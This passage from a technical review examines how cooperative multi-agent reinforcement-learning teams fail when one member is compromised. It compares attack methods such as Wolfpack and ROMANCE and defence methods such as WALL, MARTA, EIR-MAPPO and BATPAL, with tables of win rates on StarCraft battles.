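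It is still a conjecture that these errors make honest agents respond badly. Lin and colleagues' attack, which targeted the lowest $Q_{tot}$, had a weak effect, but this shows only that $Q_{tot}$ is a poor guide to harmful actions. A direct test would compare otherwise identical teams trained with and without a target that allows for occasional failures by a partner. The maximum and the mixing network can't be the whole explanation, because MAPPO has neither and its teams also lose to adversarial policies. However, MAPPO's critic relies on the same underlying assumption, since it predicts the team's reward if everyone keeps to the current policies.

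### Reading a teammate's movements

StarCraft units cannot communicate during a game, so a teammate's position and movement are useful clues to what it will do next. A compromised unit can exploit this just by moving. In one replay from the four-Marine map, Li and colleagues show a compromised Marine advancing towards the enemy. Two teammates at half health retreat, as they would if a healthy ally were coming to replace them at the front. The compromised Marine gives no cover, and another Marine, already low on health, is left exposed and dies at once.

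Retreating is normally good play here because it is part of kiting, in which a unit steps out of range so that the enemy has to chase it instead of shooting. The two Marines made a mistake only because the advancing unit was not the ally it appeared to be. In another replay, a compromised Marine walks off and two others follow it, leaving a single Marine to fight all three enemies. If the two had stayed, the fight would have been even, at three against three.

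The team that retreated had trained against adversaries, but its agents didn't separately estimate whether a particular teammate was compromised. Training with deviating partners therefore doesn't automatically stop agents from trusting a misleading movement.

These replays show what happened in selected games. Li and colleagues attribute it to a mistaken signal, but nobody can read that mistake directly from the networks. The closest experimental evidence is the earlier finding that attacks did more damage on most tasks when the compromised agent earned extra reward for steering its teammates. This supports the idea that honest agents' reactions can be exploited, but it does not show which movements they respond to or why.

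### Evidence from 82,620 tests

Li and colleagues examined the effect of training choices on a much larger scale in their study of robustness and resilience, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They trained teams on 18 simulated tasks: six with robotic hands, six with small quadrotor drones, three in traffic control and three in regulating power-grid voltage. They left out the traffic task built on Monaco's street network because its agents differ in what they observe and can do. The algorithms were MAPPO, a related algorithm called HAPPO that trains a separate policy for each agent, and MADDPG, in which each agent learns a single action for each situation and noise is added to that action during training.

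Li and colleagues trained about 3,000 teams without deliberate disturbances, one for each combination of 18 tasks, 34 training configurations and five random seeds. They then tested each team in 27 settings, for a total of 82,620 evaluations. One setting had no disturbance, 13 each had a different disturbance, and 13 started from the state in which one of those disturbances had left the team.

Six of the disturbances altered observations, six altered actions and one altered the environment, for example by changing the size of obstacles. The observation and action disturbances were random, chosen to do the most harm at each step, or learned, and each had a version for one agent and a version for all of them. For actions, the main text describes mixing in only 20% of a bad policy for a single agent, or 10% for every agent, so the results provide little evidence about a full takeover. An appendix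 contradicts this for the learned single-agent attack, stating that it acts with probability 1, which would make it the only full takeover among the 13 disturbances.

Teams that did well undisturbed also tended to be robust and resilient under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more damaging. Li and colleagues measured how closely the strength of the link followed the severity of the disturbance, and report correlations of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. For action disturbances, the robustness correlation was a weak 0.37, and it rose to 0.69 only after they removed MADDPG from the calculation. Leaving out the one algorithm that doesn't fit is a reason for caution, particularly since a compromised agent does its damage through its actions.

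Part of the link between normal performance and robustness under mild disturbances is expected, because robustness is measured by total reward and a mildly disturbed team still earns most of its usual reward. A severe disturbance requires behavior that normal training does not reward. For example, three agents can become faster and more reliable at carrying together without learning to split up when one of them stops.

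MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions than the other two algorithms. Li and colleagues attribute this to the noise MADDPG adds to actions throughout training, which would mean its agents had in effect practised with unreliable partners. The explanation is plausible, but changing the amount of noise had different effects on different tasks.

Robustness to one kind of disturbance was a poor guide to robustness to another. A team that tolerated small disturbances to every agent did not reliably tolerate a larger disturbance to one. Similarly, robustness to disturbed observations, actions or environments did not reliably carry over from one to another. Li and colleagues call these groups "uncorrelated", but their test showed only that correlations differed significantly between the groupings, not that they were zero. No team had trained against any disturbance, so the result concerns only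 robustness that arose by accident. The lead author's papers conflict on whether robustness from deliberate training transfers. The 2025 study cites the belief-based method from the Bayesian-game paper as robust to disturbed actions but vulnerable to disturbed observations, but the Bayesian-game paper reports that the method stayed robust to observation attacks it had never encountered.

On average, choosing the best ordinary training settings for each task raised undisturbed performance by 52.6%, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%. These figures are probably optimistic, since Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same measures they reported. Training the critic at a higher learning rate than the policy consistently helped. Some other recommendations were less stable. For example, replacing the standard ReLU units with "leaky" ones helped when it was the only change, but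 had a slightly negative weight in an analysis of combined settings.

The early-stopping result is the most direct evidence about the causes of avoidable loss. A team's robustness and resilience kept changing after its normal reward had levelled off. Saving the version with the best total on all three measures, instead of the last version, improved robustness by 13.6% on average and normal performance by only 2.9%. Again, the selection used disturbances that were also part of the test. Still, teams with nearly the same normal reward can differ a good deal in robustness, and training on normal reward alone does nothing to favour the more robust one.

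### Shared networks

Many teams use one network for all their agents, which speeds up learning because each agent's experience trains the others. Sharing the network could also spread a weakness, because an observation or a teammate's movement that misleads one agent should mislead any other agent that sees something similar. According to Li and colleagues, sharing also presumes that all agents follow the same policy, so the shared policy becomes more vulnerable when a disturbance makes some of them depart from it.

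In the study, sharing one network among agents significantly lowered average performance across the three measures. But undisturbed performance fell too, so the shared teams may have been less robust simply because they had learned the task less well. Many of the tasks give agents different roles, such as controlling different parts of a power grid, and one network has trouble learning several roles at once. Sharing helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents are alike, and in ordinary StarCraft play. MAPPO teams on 2s3z earned an average reward of 28.74 with a shared network and 25.21 without, and in a battle of three Marines against three, they earned 18.62 with sharing and 11.58 without. On two simulated running robots, whose joints do different jobs, separate networks earned over 40% more than shared ones.

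None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a compromised teammate. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a different problem, in learning to cooperate, where a shared policy takes in the exploration noise and shifting feedback of many agents at once. The claim that sharing a network makes a team easier to attack remains a conjecture until someone attacks shared and separate networks that perform equally well without an attack.

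## Training a team against worst-case teammates

If honest agents respond badly to a deviating teammate because they never met one in training, the obvious remedy is to train them with one. The most demanding form of this idea prepares the team for the worst teammate possible. It looks for a max-min policy, which earns as much as possible against the most harmful adversary:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{c,\ \hat{\pi}^c}\ J(\hat{\pi}^c, \pi^{-c}).$$

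Here $c$ is the compromised member, and $\hat{\pi}^c$ is the policy it runs instead of its own. Nobody can solve this exactly for a StarCraft team, so researchers approximate the solution iteratively. They freeze the team and train an attacker on the team's reward with the sign reversed. Then they freeze the attacker, train the team on games with that attacker interfering, and repeat with an attacker trained against the improved team.

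Each half of the loop is an ordinary learning problem. The attacker is trained with the single-agent search used in the attack experiments. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* that the team's problem is still a Dec-POMDP when it faces an attacker whose policy is fixed, so QMIX or a similar algorithm can train the team. The full loop is less reliable, because a team that learns to beat the newest attacker may forget how to beat an earlier one.

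The method came from work on single robots. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), or RARL, trained simulated walkers and swimmers while a second learner applied forces to destabilise them, and reported that they performed better even without the adversary. Teams trained this way have not always performed better when no adversary is present.

### The price of caution

A max-min policy can lower the three carriers' average score. Carrying earns them more on average when $p$, the chance that one member idles, is below 0.5. A max-min team ignores $p$ and works alone, because the worst result of working alone is 4 and the worst result of carrying is 0. If a member idles in one game in a thousand, the team averages almost 4 points less per game than it would by carrying.

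A team trained against worst-case teammates can still give up reward when agents can watch each other. Over ten rounds, trying to carry together once and splitting up only if that fails earns 100 points with an honest team and 36 with a permanent idler, while working alone from the start earns 60 and 40. A strict max-min team still works alone because that guarantees 40 points rather than 36, even though trying once loses only 4 points with an idler and gains 40 with an honest team. If the teammate is an idler with probability $p$, trying once earns $100-64p$ on average and working alone earns $60-20p$, so trying once is better unless $p$ exceeds about 0.91.

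Practical methods rarely train a team against an unlimited adversary. They limit how much it can change an action, how often it can interfere, or when it benefits from interfering.

### From small nudges to hostile members

An early method for teams of learning agents, M3DDPG, limits the size of the change. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, built it on MADDPG, where each agent has a critic that takes everyone's actions as input. Each agent learns as if all the others were acting against it. To find their worst actions, the algorithm would have to minimise the critic's output over every possible combination, which is far too slow when actions are continuous. It takes a single step instead. For agent $i$, it shifts the action $a_j$ of every other agent $j$ by

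$$\hat{\epsilon}_j = -\alpha_j \frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{a_j} Q_i(x, a_1, \ldots, a_N),$$

where $x$ is the state information. The gradient $g_j$ points in the direction that raises agent $i$'s expected reward fastest, so the shift goes the opposite way. Its size $\alpha_j$ is hard to choose. At zero the method is plain MADDPG, and if the shift is too large the agents may fail to learn. Li, Wu and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

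Li, Wu and colleagues tested M3DDPG on four tasks in which cooperating agents also face an opponent, such as three predators chasing a faster prey. They froze the cooperating agents and trained a new opponent solely to minimize their reward. The M3DDPG agents earned more than MADDPG agents on all four tasks. However, the hostile agent was never a teammate, and training against small shifts in other agents' actions is poor preparation for a teammate that defects. For example, an agent that has practised carrying an object with partners who lift slightly too weakly has not learned what to do when a partner stops lifting. Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one gradient step finds only locally bad situations, and that the agents may do badly against opponents with drastically different strategies.

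*ROMAX* (2021) improves the search for the worst case by replacing M3DDPG's single step with a convex relaxation, a simplified form of the critic that can bound the worst case over a range of actions. It reports a combined score for playing both sides of a game. On one task, MADDPG scored −2.19, M3DDPG −1.53 and ROMAX −0.05. On another, M3DDPG did slightly worse than MADDPG (−1.55 against −1.46), while ROMAX reached −0.81. M3DDPG's weakness was therefore at least partly in its search for the worst case.

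A more direct way to prepare a team for a hostile member is to train it with one. In *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) trained "protagonists", which learn to do the task despite failures, alongside "antagonists", which learn malicious behaviour. The antagonists can then be used to test other teams. In a follow-up, *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier training methods fixed the number of changed agents, in extreme cases leaving only one productive member. Their method, RADAR, varies the sizes of the two competing groups so that the protagonists do not learn a plan that works against only one number of antagonists. It had better worst-case performance than standard methods in two simulated domains.

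### A budget and a varied set of attackers

If the attacker is too strong, every game ends in defeat whatever the honest agents do, and they learn nothing. ROMANCE, the method of Yuan and colleagues, therefore lets the attacker change at most $K$ actions per game:

$$\sum_t \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{a}_t^i \neq a_t^i\big] \leq K,$$

where $a_t^i$ is the action that agent $i$ chose and $\hat{a}_t^i$ the one it was forced to take. The attacker may strike a different agent each time. It learns only whom to strike and when, because the forced action is always the one that the agent's own network scores lowest. (On the original StarCraft team, always taking that action was nearly as harmful as a learned policy.) A penalty on frequent strikes discourages the attacker from using up its budget at the start of the battle.

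ROMANCE also trains several attackers at once and rewards them for choosing different targets in the same situation. It keeps an archive of earlier attackers and adds a new one if it behaves differently enough from the most similar attacker already there. Otherwise, ROMANCE keeps one of the two at random. When the archive is full, it deletes the oldest attacker. Each round of training draws attackers from the archive, favouring the most harmful, so the team keeps facing old attackers as well as new ones.

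Yuan and colleagues tested this on six StarCraft battles with budgets of four to eight forced actions. The comparison included RARL, which uses a single learned attacker, and RAP, which draws at random from a population of attackers but doesn't try to keep them different from one another. The table gives win rates averaged over the six battles.

| Training | No attack | Random attack | Unseen evolved attackers |
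|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 95.3% | 74.6% | 32.4% |
| Random attacks | 96.4% | 76.3% | 53.5% |
| RARL | 87.4% | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| RAP | 93.7% | 80.0% | 69.7% |
| ROMANCE | 96.2% | 83.4% | 83.1% |

Training against one learned attacker raised the win rate against strong attackers by 25 points but lowered it by 8 points when nobody attacked. It also made the team perform worse against purely random interference than a team without this training. Yuan and colleagues attribute the first loss to the pessimism of worst-case training. The second looks more like overfitting, since a generally cautious team should not be more easily disrupted by random errors. Unstable training may explain part of both losses. On one map, the confidence interval for RARL's win rate without an attack was plus or minus 27.5 points.

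ROMANCE avoided both losses, but its advantage in the last column is probably inflated. The unseen attackers came from separate runs of ROMANCE's own attack generator, so only ROMANCE had trained against that style of attack.

Robustness also declined steadily beyond the training budget. On 2s3z, a ROMANCE team trained with eight forced actions per game won 81.6% of its games when tested with eight, 66.7% with ten and 41.5% with fourteen. Plain QMIX's win rate fell from 26.7% to 2.8% over the same range.

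These budgets are small. In the collusion experiments of Niu and colleagues, a battle on MMM, one of the same six maps, lasted about 55 steps. Ten agents make about 550 choices in that time, so a budget of eight changes under 2% of them. Even so few forced actions can defeat an ordinary team, but a team that withstands them may still fail against a member that stays hostile for the whole battle.

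The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) treats ROMANCE as an early example of attackers and defenders evolving together, an approach that later work applies to language models.

### Wolfpack: striking the agents that respond

Each ROMANCE attacker targets one agent at a time, which leaves the others free to compensate. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack designed to prevent this. It forces a bad action on one randomly chosen agent, then, for the next three steps, forces bad actions on the agents most likely to respond. It chooses the actions that minimise $Q_{tot}$, the team's estimated future reward, given the other agents' actions.

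To pick the responders, the attack first measures how far the initial strike lowers $Q_{tot}$:

$$\Delta Q_{tot} = Q_{tot}(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) - Q_{tot}(s_t, \hat{\mathbf{a}}_t).$$

The attack then computes how one learning step to reduce this drop would change the other agents' action scores $Q_j$. It converts the old and new scores into probabilities and selects the $m$ agents whose probabilities change most. It therefore uses the team's learning rule to predict which agents would help, rather than observing which ones do.

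Timing matters too. A Transformer trained on recorded games predicts the states and observations of the coming steps, and from these the attack estimates $D_t$, the total drop in $Q_{tot}$ if it were to begin at step $t$. It looks 20 steps ahead and begins at step $t$ with probability

$$P_t = \frac{\exp(D_t/T)}{\sum_{l=t}^{t+19} \exp(D_l/T)}.$$

A low temperature $T$ concentrates attacks on the moments that look most damaging, and a high one spreads them out.

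The matching defence, WALL, trains the team under this attack. Lee and colleagues started every method from a QMIX team trained for a million steps, then trained it with that method for three million more. Besides the earlier methods, they tested ERNIE. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that ERNIE discourages policies that react sharply to small changes in what an agent observes. The table gives average win rates over the same six battles that Yuan and colleagues used.

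| Training | No attack | Random attack | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| RARL | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| RAP | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| ERNIE | 99.1% | 82.7% | 76.0% | 50.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

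ROMANCE again did well against evolved attackers, but against Wolfpack it did no better than training with random attacks. Its archive of attackers was apparently not varied enough, since every attacker in it targeted single agents. Accidental robustness seldom carries over from one kind of disturbance to another. Here, robustness from deliberate training didn't carry over either, even though both attacks work by forcing agents' actions.

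WALL is the exception, as it beat ROMANCE against ROMANCE's own kind of attacker and beat the randomly trained team against random attacks. This is probably because a Wolfpack attack disables several agents at once, so a team that copes with it can also cope with losing one. In a replay of 2s3z, the WALL team's remaining units protected those under attack and won, while a plain QMIX team facing the same attack lost every unit.

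Two details make the size of these gains uncertain. First, Lee and colleagues count their budget in steps rather than forced actions. On the map with eight Marines a side, a four-step Wolfpack attack can force ten actions (one in the first step and three in each of the next three), while a single-agent attacker could force only four in the same number of steps. Part of Wolfpack's strength may therefore come from forcing more actions. That can't explain all of it, because versions that chose the responders and the moment at random did less damage on both maps where Lee and colleagues tried them. Second, the evolved attackers seem weaker here than in the original study. They cut plain QMIX's win rate only to 69.6%, compared with 32.4% on the same six maps in the original. The two studies may have used different budgets or training lengths, so their win rates are not comparable.

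WALL's caution does not lower its win rate when nobody attacks, which is 99.4% compared with 98.7% for plain QMIX. Each game allows only one or two short attacks, so most of it is undisturbed and agents are still rewarded for cooperating during training. However, plain QMIX already wins so often that these battles could hardly show a small benefit or loss. They may also lack the conflict in the carrying example, where the safe choice and the best choice are different actions.

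The most harmful attack was not the best one to train with, so the literal max-min recipe, which always trains on the strongest attack available, would have made the wrong choice in some of these cases. Choosing the first target to minimise $Q_{tot}$ made the attack slightly stronger on one map, but teams trained against randomly chosen first targets were more robust. A very low temperature made the attacks predictable and the resulting teams weaker against attacks with other timings. For the team of eight Marines, training worked best with three responders per attack, and the team had trouble learning at all with four.

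### MARTA: faults only where they hurt

Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, address excessive caution more directly. They argue that an adversary active at every step teaches agents to be careful everywhere, including where a fault would hardly matter. Their method, MARTA, adds two learners to the training. A Switcher decides at each step whether a member should fail and which one, and an Adversary then controls the failing member, either at random or so as to do the most harm. Every fault costs the Switcher a fixed amount $c$, so it maximises

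$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r_t + c\, \mathbf{1}[\text{a member fails at } t]\big)\right].$$

The Switcher gains from triggering a fault only if the fault lowers the team's expected reward by more than $c$. In the carrying example, an idle teammate lowers the reward by 10 points if the team carries and by only 2 if its members work alone. With $c$ set to 3, the Switcher would interfere with carrying but not with working alone. As $c$ approaches zero, the Switcher can interfere all the time, and MARTA becomes ordinary max-min training. Since a good value of $c$ is not always obvious, a variant called MARTA-B gives the Switcher a fixed number of faults for all of training and lets it see how many remain.

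In Traffic Junction, where agents must cross a road network without colliding, the Switcher learned to concentrate its faults at intersections and at the points where agents enter and leave. In a different task, triggering faults at random moments worked much worse. Mguni and colleagues also prove that the training converges to a unique max-min value, but the proof covers only learners that store their values in a table or represent them with a linear function, not the neural networks used in the experiments.

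The results favour MARTA but are weak evidence that it produces a robust team. Adding it to QMIX raised the final reward under faults by 11% in Traffic Junction, 45% in Level-Based Foraging and 21% in a pursuit task. The largest gain, 117%, came in a three-Marine battle with VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX that adds the agents' scores together. The average reward there rose from 2.57 to 5.57, but over only three training runs, and the unprotected team's standard deviation was 3.14. On 2s3z, MARTA raised QMIX's reward from 4.87 to 6.08, while Lin and colleagues' unprepared team earned 11.10 on the same map with a Stalker acting at random throughout. If the two studies used the same reward scale and game version, which they may not have, both of the newer teams were playing badly and the percentages describe improvements on a very low base. These rewards also come from tests with faults present,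 so they do not show whether MARTA avoids harming the performance of healthy teams, the problem that motivated it.

Mguni and colleagues compared MARTA with EIR, the belief-based method from the Bayesian-game paper, on four tasks. The two did about equally well when the same agent failed occasionally in both training and testing. MARTA did better on every task when any agent could fail at any step, a pattern absent from training. EIR assumes that one member is compromised for the whole game, so when faults move between agents, there is no single compromised member for it to identify.

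## Policies that infer which teammate is compromised

A max-min team is cautious in every game, including the many in which nobody is compromised. If agents could work out during play whether a teammate has gone wrong, they could cooperate fully with an honest one and protect themselves only from a bad one. For this, each agent keeps a belief, its current probability that a given teammate is compromised, and its policy uses the belief as an input when it chooses an action. (A separate detector only raises an alarm, and something else has to decide how to respond.)

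Li and colleagues treat this situation as a Bayesian game, in which chance assigns each agent a fixed, hidden type, cooperative or adversarial. An honest agent starts from a prior probability $b$ that a teammate is adversarial. After each observation $o$ it updates $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b' = \frac{b\,P(o \mid \text{adversarial})}{b\,P(o \mid \text{adversarial}) + (1-b)\,P(o \mid \text{cooperative})}.$$

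### The carriers' belief

Suppose two of the three carriers trust each other but give the third a 0.1 chance of being compromised. They watch it move before they lift. A compromised agent drifts away from the object in 90% of its moves and an honest one in 10%. One drift raises the belief that the third agent is compromised from 0.1 to $0.09/(0.09+0.09) = 0.5$, and a second raises it to 0.9. If the team has only one lift to decide on, the break-even belief is 0.5, so carrying and working alone are equally good after one drift. After the second drift the team should work alone, which earns 4.2 points on average, while carrying earns 1. With ten lifts left, the break-even belief is about 0.91, so at 0.9 one more attempt is just worth making for what it reveals about the third agent.

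Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of optimal policy. An *ex ante* policy maximises the average over the prior $p(\theta)$ throughout the game, while an *ex interim* policy maximises the average over the current belief $p(\theta \mid H)$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big].$$

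Here $\theta$ lists the agents' types, and $V_\theta(s)$ is the team's expected reward from state $s$ given those types. When the prior probability of a compromised teammate is 0.1, the ex ante carriers always carry. They earn 10 with an honest teammate and 0 with a compromised one, or 9 on average. Ex interim carriers who watch two moves, and split up only if they see two drifts, earn 9.96 with an honest teammate and 3.24 with a compromised one, or 9.29 on average. The gain comes from games with a compromised teammate, while an honest team loses only 0.04. Li and colleagues class earlier robust training methods such as RADAR as ex ante, with M3DDPG as the extreme case in which every agent is treated as an adversary.

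The calculation depends on how well the team knows the adversary's habits. A compromised agent that stays beside the object until the lift looks more honest than most honest agents. After two steady moves, the team's belief that the agent is compromised falls to about 0.001, so the team lifts and earns nothing. To account for this, researchers look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every policy is optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the policies that all agents, including the adversary, actually use. If adversaries always imitate honest movement, movement carries no information and the belief should stay at 0.1.

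A fixed type is also a strong assumption. If an attacker hijacks a teammate halfway through the game, after it has made five steady moves, the teammate would have to drift six times before the belief got back to 0.5.

### EIR-MAPPO

Real agents cannot apply Bayes' rule exactly, because they would need to know how probable each observation is under every teammate's policy. Li and colleagues' method, EIR-MAPPO ("ex interim robust MAPPO"), instead uses a recurrent neural network that reads one agent's observations and outputs a probability $p$ that a teammate is compromised. The simulator records the true type $\theta$, so training can minimise the prediction error $-\theta \log p - (1-\theta)\log(1-p)$. Half the training games have no compromised agent, and in the rest the attacker controls one agent picked at random.

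The policy and the critic both take the belief as an input. For agent $i$, the critic learns the value of $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$, the joint action after the attacker's substitution:

$$Q^i(s, \bar{\mathbf{a}}, b^i) = R(s, \bar{\mathbf{a}}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid H'^i)\ \mathbb{E}_{\bar{\mathbf{a}}'}\big[Q^i(s', \bar{\mathbf{a}}', b'^i) \mid \theta\big]\Big].$$

The value is the current reward plus the discounted value of the next step, averaged over the possible types, weighted by the updated belief. The team's policy maximises this value and the adversary's minimises it.

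In theory, the adversary should learn much faster than the team, so that the team always trains against something close to the worst adversary for its current policy. Li and colleagues found that giving the adversary a higher learning rate could make training unstable, so they gave both sides the same rate but updated the adversary after every batch of games and the team only after every fifth batch, or every tenth in their simplest task.

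The simplest task shows why an agent needs to know whether its partner is honest. Two agents play 100 rounds. In one state they score by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different ones. An agent should be predictable with an honest partner, but should choose by coin toss with a hostile one, which can exploit any pattern. Choosing by coin toss wins about half the rounds.

Li and colleagues froze each trained team and then trained a new attacker against each of its members. On this game, on Level-Based Foraging and on the battle of four Marines against three, EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward possible under attack and matched the oracle defender. Without an attack, it did about as well as plain MAPPO. When they averaged results over a wider range of disruptions, including members that act at random and attackers trained against other teams, EIR-MAPPO beat the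 other methods by 25% in the Marines battle and by about 6% on the other two tasks.

It is less certain how much of this the belief explains. The natural comparison is Li and colleagues' ex ante version, which has the same training without the belief. But according to the published settings, the policy network has no memory and only the belief network is recurrent, so removing the belief seems to have removed the agents' memory too. A fairer test would have used a policy with memory but no belief, since such a policy can learn to react to a drifting teammate without computing a probability.

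The guarantee is also limited. Li and colleagues prove that the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante one against the worst adversary, but only as time goes to infinity. StarCraft battles end after a few dozen steps, and a Marine that dies before the belief settles is lost for the rest of the battle. The proof also relies on the belief converging to the true type, which can't happen if the compromised agent has so far behaved exactly like an honest one. A separate proof that training converges assumes, among other things, that a stable equilibrium exists. Li and colleagues say that finding a guarantee without such restrictive assumptions is an open problem.

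The lead author's 2024 and 2025 papers disagree on whether EIR-MAPPO withstands disturbed observations. The 2024 paper reports that it does, after testing adversarial noise at three strengths on one agent's observations. It argues that the agent's teammates face just another badly behaved partner.

Both papers may be right, because the argument applies only to the teammates of the agent with the noisy observations. That agent's belief network also receives the false data, which may lead the agent to distrust honest partners. And if noise reaches every agent, as in some of the 2025 study's disturbances, no agent has a reliable belief. This explanation is a conjecture that only a direct test could settle.

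### Grading the adversaries

EIR-MAPPO trains only against an adversary that does as much harm as it can. A broken agent does not try to do harm, and an attacker may have some other goal, so real deviations may look quite different. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, replace the two types with a graded scale. Their method, BATPAL, sorts adversaries by how much they cost a fixed reference team, which is an ordinary MAPPO team with policy $\pi_0$. Let $V_{\max}$ be the reference team's expected reward with no adversary, and $V_{\min}$ its expected reward under the most harmful policy for the compromised member $c$. An adversarial policy $\hat\pi^c$ has severity

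$$\eta(\hat\pi^c) = \frac{V_{\max} - V(\hat\pi^c, \pi_0^{-c})}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}},$$

which runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as harmful as possible). BATPAL divides this range into $K$ equal levels and trains one policy to do well against the worst adversary in each level.

For a single lift, the reference carriers always carry, so $V_{\max}$ is 10, $V_{\min}$ is 0, and a member that idles with probability $q$ has severity $q$. With four levels, the mildest covers $q$ up to 0.25. Against the worst member in that level, carrying earns 7.5 and working alone earns 5.5, so the team should carry. In the two most severe levels, it should work alone. A plain max-min team works alone in every case.

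Kazari and Dán bound the team's regret, which is the gap between its reward and the best possible reward against the same adversary. A policy tuned to level $k$ has a regret of at most

$$\frac{k\,(V_{\max} - V_{\min})}{K}.$$

No policy can earn more than $V_{\max}$. By the definition of the level, the reference team earns at least $V_{\max} - k(V_{\max}-V_{\min})/K$ against any adversary in it, and a policy that is optimal for the level guarantees at least as much. That policy therefore falls short of $V_{\max}$ by at most $k(V_{\max}-V_{\min})/K$, which proves the limit. On 2s3z, with four levels and Kazari and Dán's values of $V_{\max} = 15.3$ and $V_{\min} = 4$, the limits are 2.8, 5.7, 8.5 and 11.3.

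This is a weak result. The argument proves the same bound for the undefended reference team, so the bound can't establish that BATPAL improves on that team. The result also assumes that agents observe the full state and that the policy is already tuned to the right member and level, which a deployed team would have to infer.

The severity levels matter more for training, where they force the adversaries to differ. The adversary for each level must do as much harm as possible to the current team while its effect on the reference team stays between the level's edges, $l$ and $h$. It therefore plays two sets of games, one with each team, and minimises

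$$V_{\text{current}} - \lambda \log(V_{\text{ref}} - l) - \lambda \log(h - V_{\text{ref}}).$$

The logarithms impose a steep penalty near either edge of the adversary's level. If the adversary leaves its level anyway, the next update only moves it back. A recurrent belief network then estimates which member is compromised and at what level. With $N$ agents and $K$ levels, there are $NK+1$ possibilities, or 21 on 2s3z with four levels. Training took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as plain MAPPO, compared with 2.1 to 3.5 times for EIR-MAPPO.

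### Ten adversaries on 2s3z

Kazari and Dán tested each team against ten adversaries. Four came from BATPAL's own training, and three came from the training of EIR-MAPPO, RAP and Gen-Maxmin. The Gen-Maxmin adversary acts harmfully at about half its steps and cooperates at the rest. None of the teams had faced the other three before. One of these only minimises the team's reward, and the other two also try to look normal. The oracle defender is a separate team for each adversary, trained against that adversary and told its type. The table gives win rates on 2s3z.

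| Adversary | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | Plain MAPPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% | 98% | 94% | 96% | 100% |
| BATPAL, level 1 (mildest) | 66% | 49% | 84% | 79% | 58% | 96% |
| BATPAL, level 2 | 55% | 12% | 18% | 39% | 11% | 94% |
| BATPAL, level 3 | 60% | 9% | 0% | 9% | 0% | 73% |
| BATPAL, level 4 | 70% | 7% | 5% | 8% | 0% | 73% |
| From EIR-MAPPO's training | 38% | 20% | 4% | 17% | 0% | 65% |
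| From Gen-Maxmin's training | 50% | 15% | 64% | 47% | 8% | 69% |
| From RAP's training | 51% | 19% | 1% | 58% | 0% | 64% |
| Unseen, minimises reward | 72% | 35% | 22% | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| Unseen, partly disguised | 52% | 27% | 12% | 21% | 10% | 83% |
| Unseen, more disguised | 71% | 56% | 57% | 74% | 38% | 90% |

Against the unseen reward-minimising attacker, BATPAL won 72% of its games, close to the oracle's 75% and about twice EIR-MAPPO's 35%. The original StarCraft experiment left open whether plain MAPPO's loss was avoidable. Most of it is, since the oracle, which was trained for this attacker, achieved its win rate on 2s3z with one member hostile throughout.

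Averaged over all ten adversaries, the win rates are 58% for BATPAL, 37% for RAP, 27% for Gen-Maxmin and 25% for EIR-MAPPO. RAP keeps no explicit belief, yet it beat EIR-MAPPO, which keeps one. Variety among the training adversaries may therefore matter more than inference on this map. The averages favor BATPAL because it had trained against four of the ten adversaries.

Kazari and Dán write that BATPAL almost always beats the other robust methods on the attacks those methods trained against, but in their four main environments it does so in only 7 of 12 cases. In a further battle with eleven Marines, BATPAL averaged 61% over seven attacks, compared with 59% for RAP.

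BATPAL fell short of the oracle by 30, 39, 13 and 3 points on its own four levels, from mildest to most severe. The regret bound grows with severity, so one might expect the shortfall to grow too. A mildly harmful teammate is probably harder to tell from an honest one, and the bound ignores this difficulty because it assumes that the team knows the level. Against the unseen reward-minimiser, BATPAL scored 16% with three levels, 72% with four and 79% with five. The theory does not predict the large jump between three and four levels, and training on this map may just be unstable.

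Each unseen attacker seems to have been one fixed policy used against every team, since the oracle could train against it. An attacker trained against the finished BATPAL team, as in Li and colleagues' tests, might do more damage.

Kazari and Dán also tested the ROMANCE team, which had trained with a small budget of forced actions. It won 97% of undisturbed games and 5% against the unseen reward-minimiser. They call the comparison unfair because ROMANCE was not designed for a member that stays hostile all game, but the result confirms that its robustness doesn't extend to that case.

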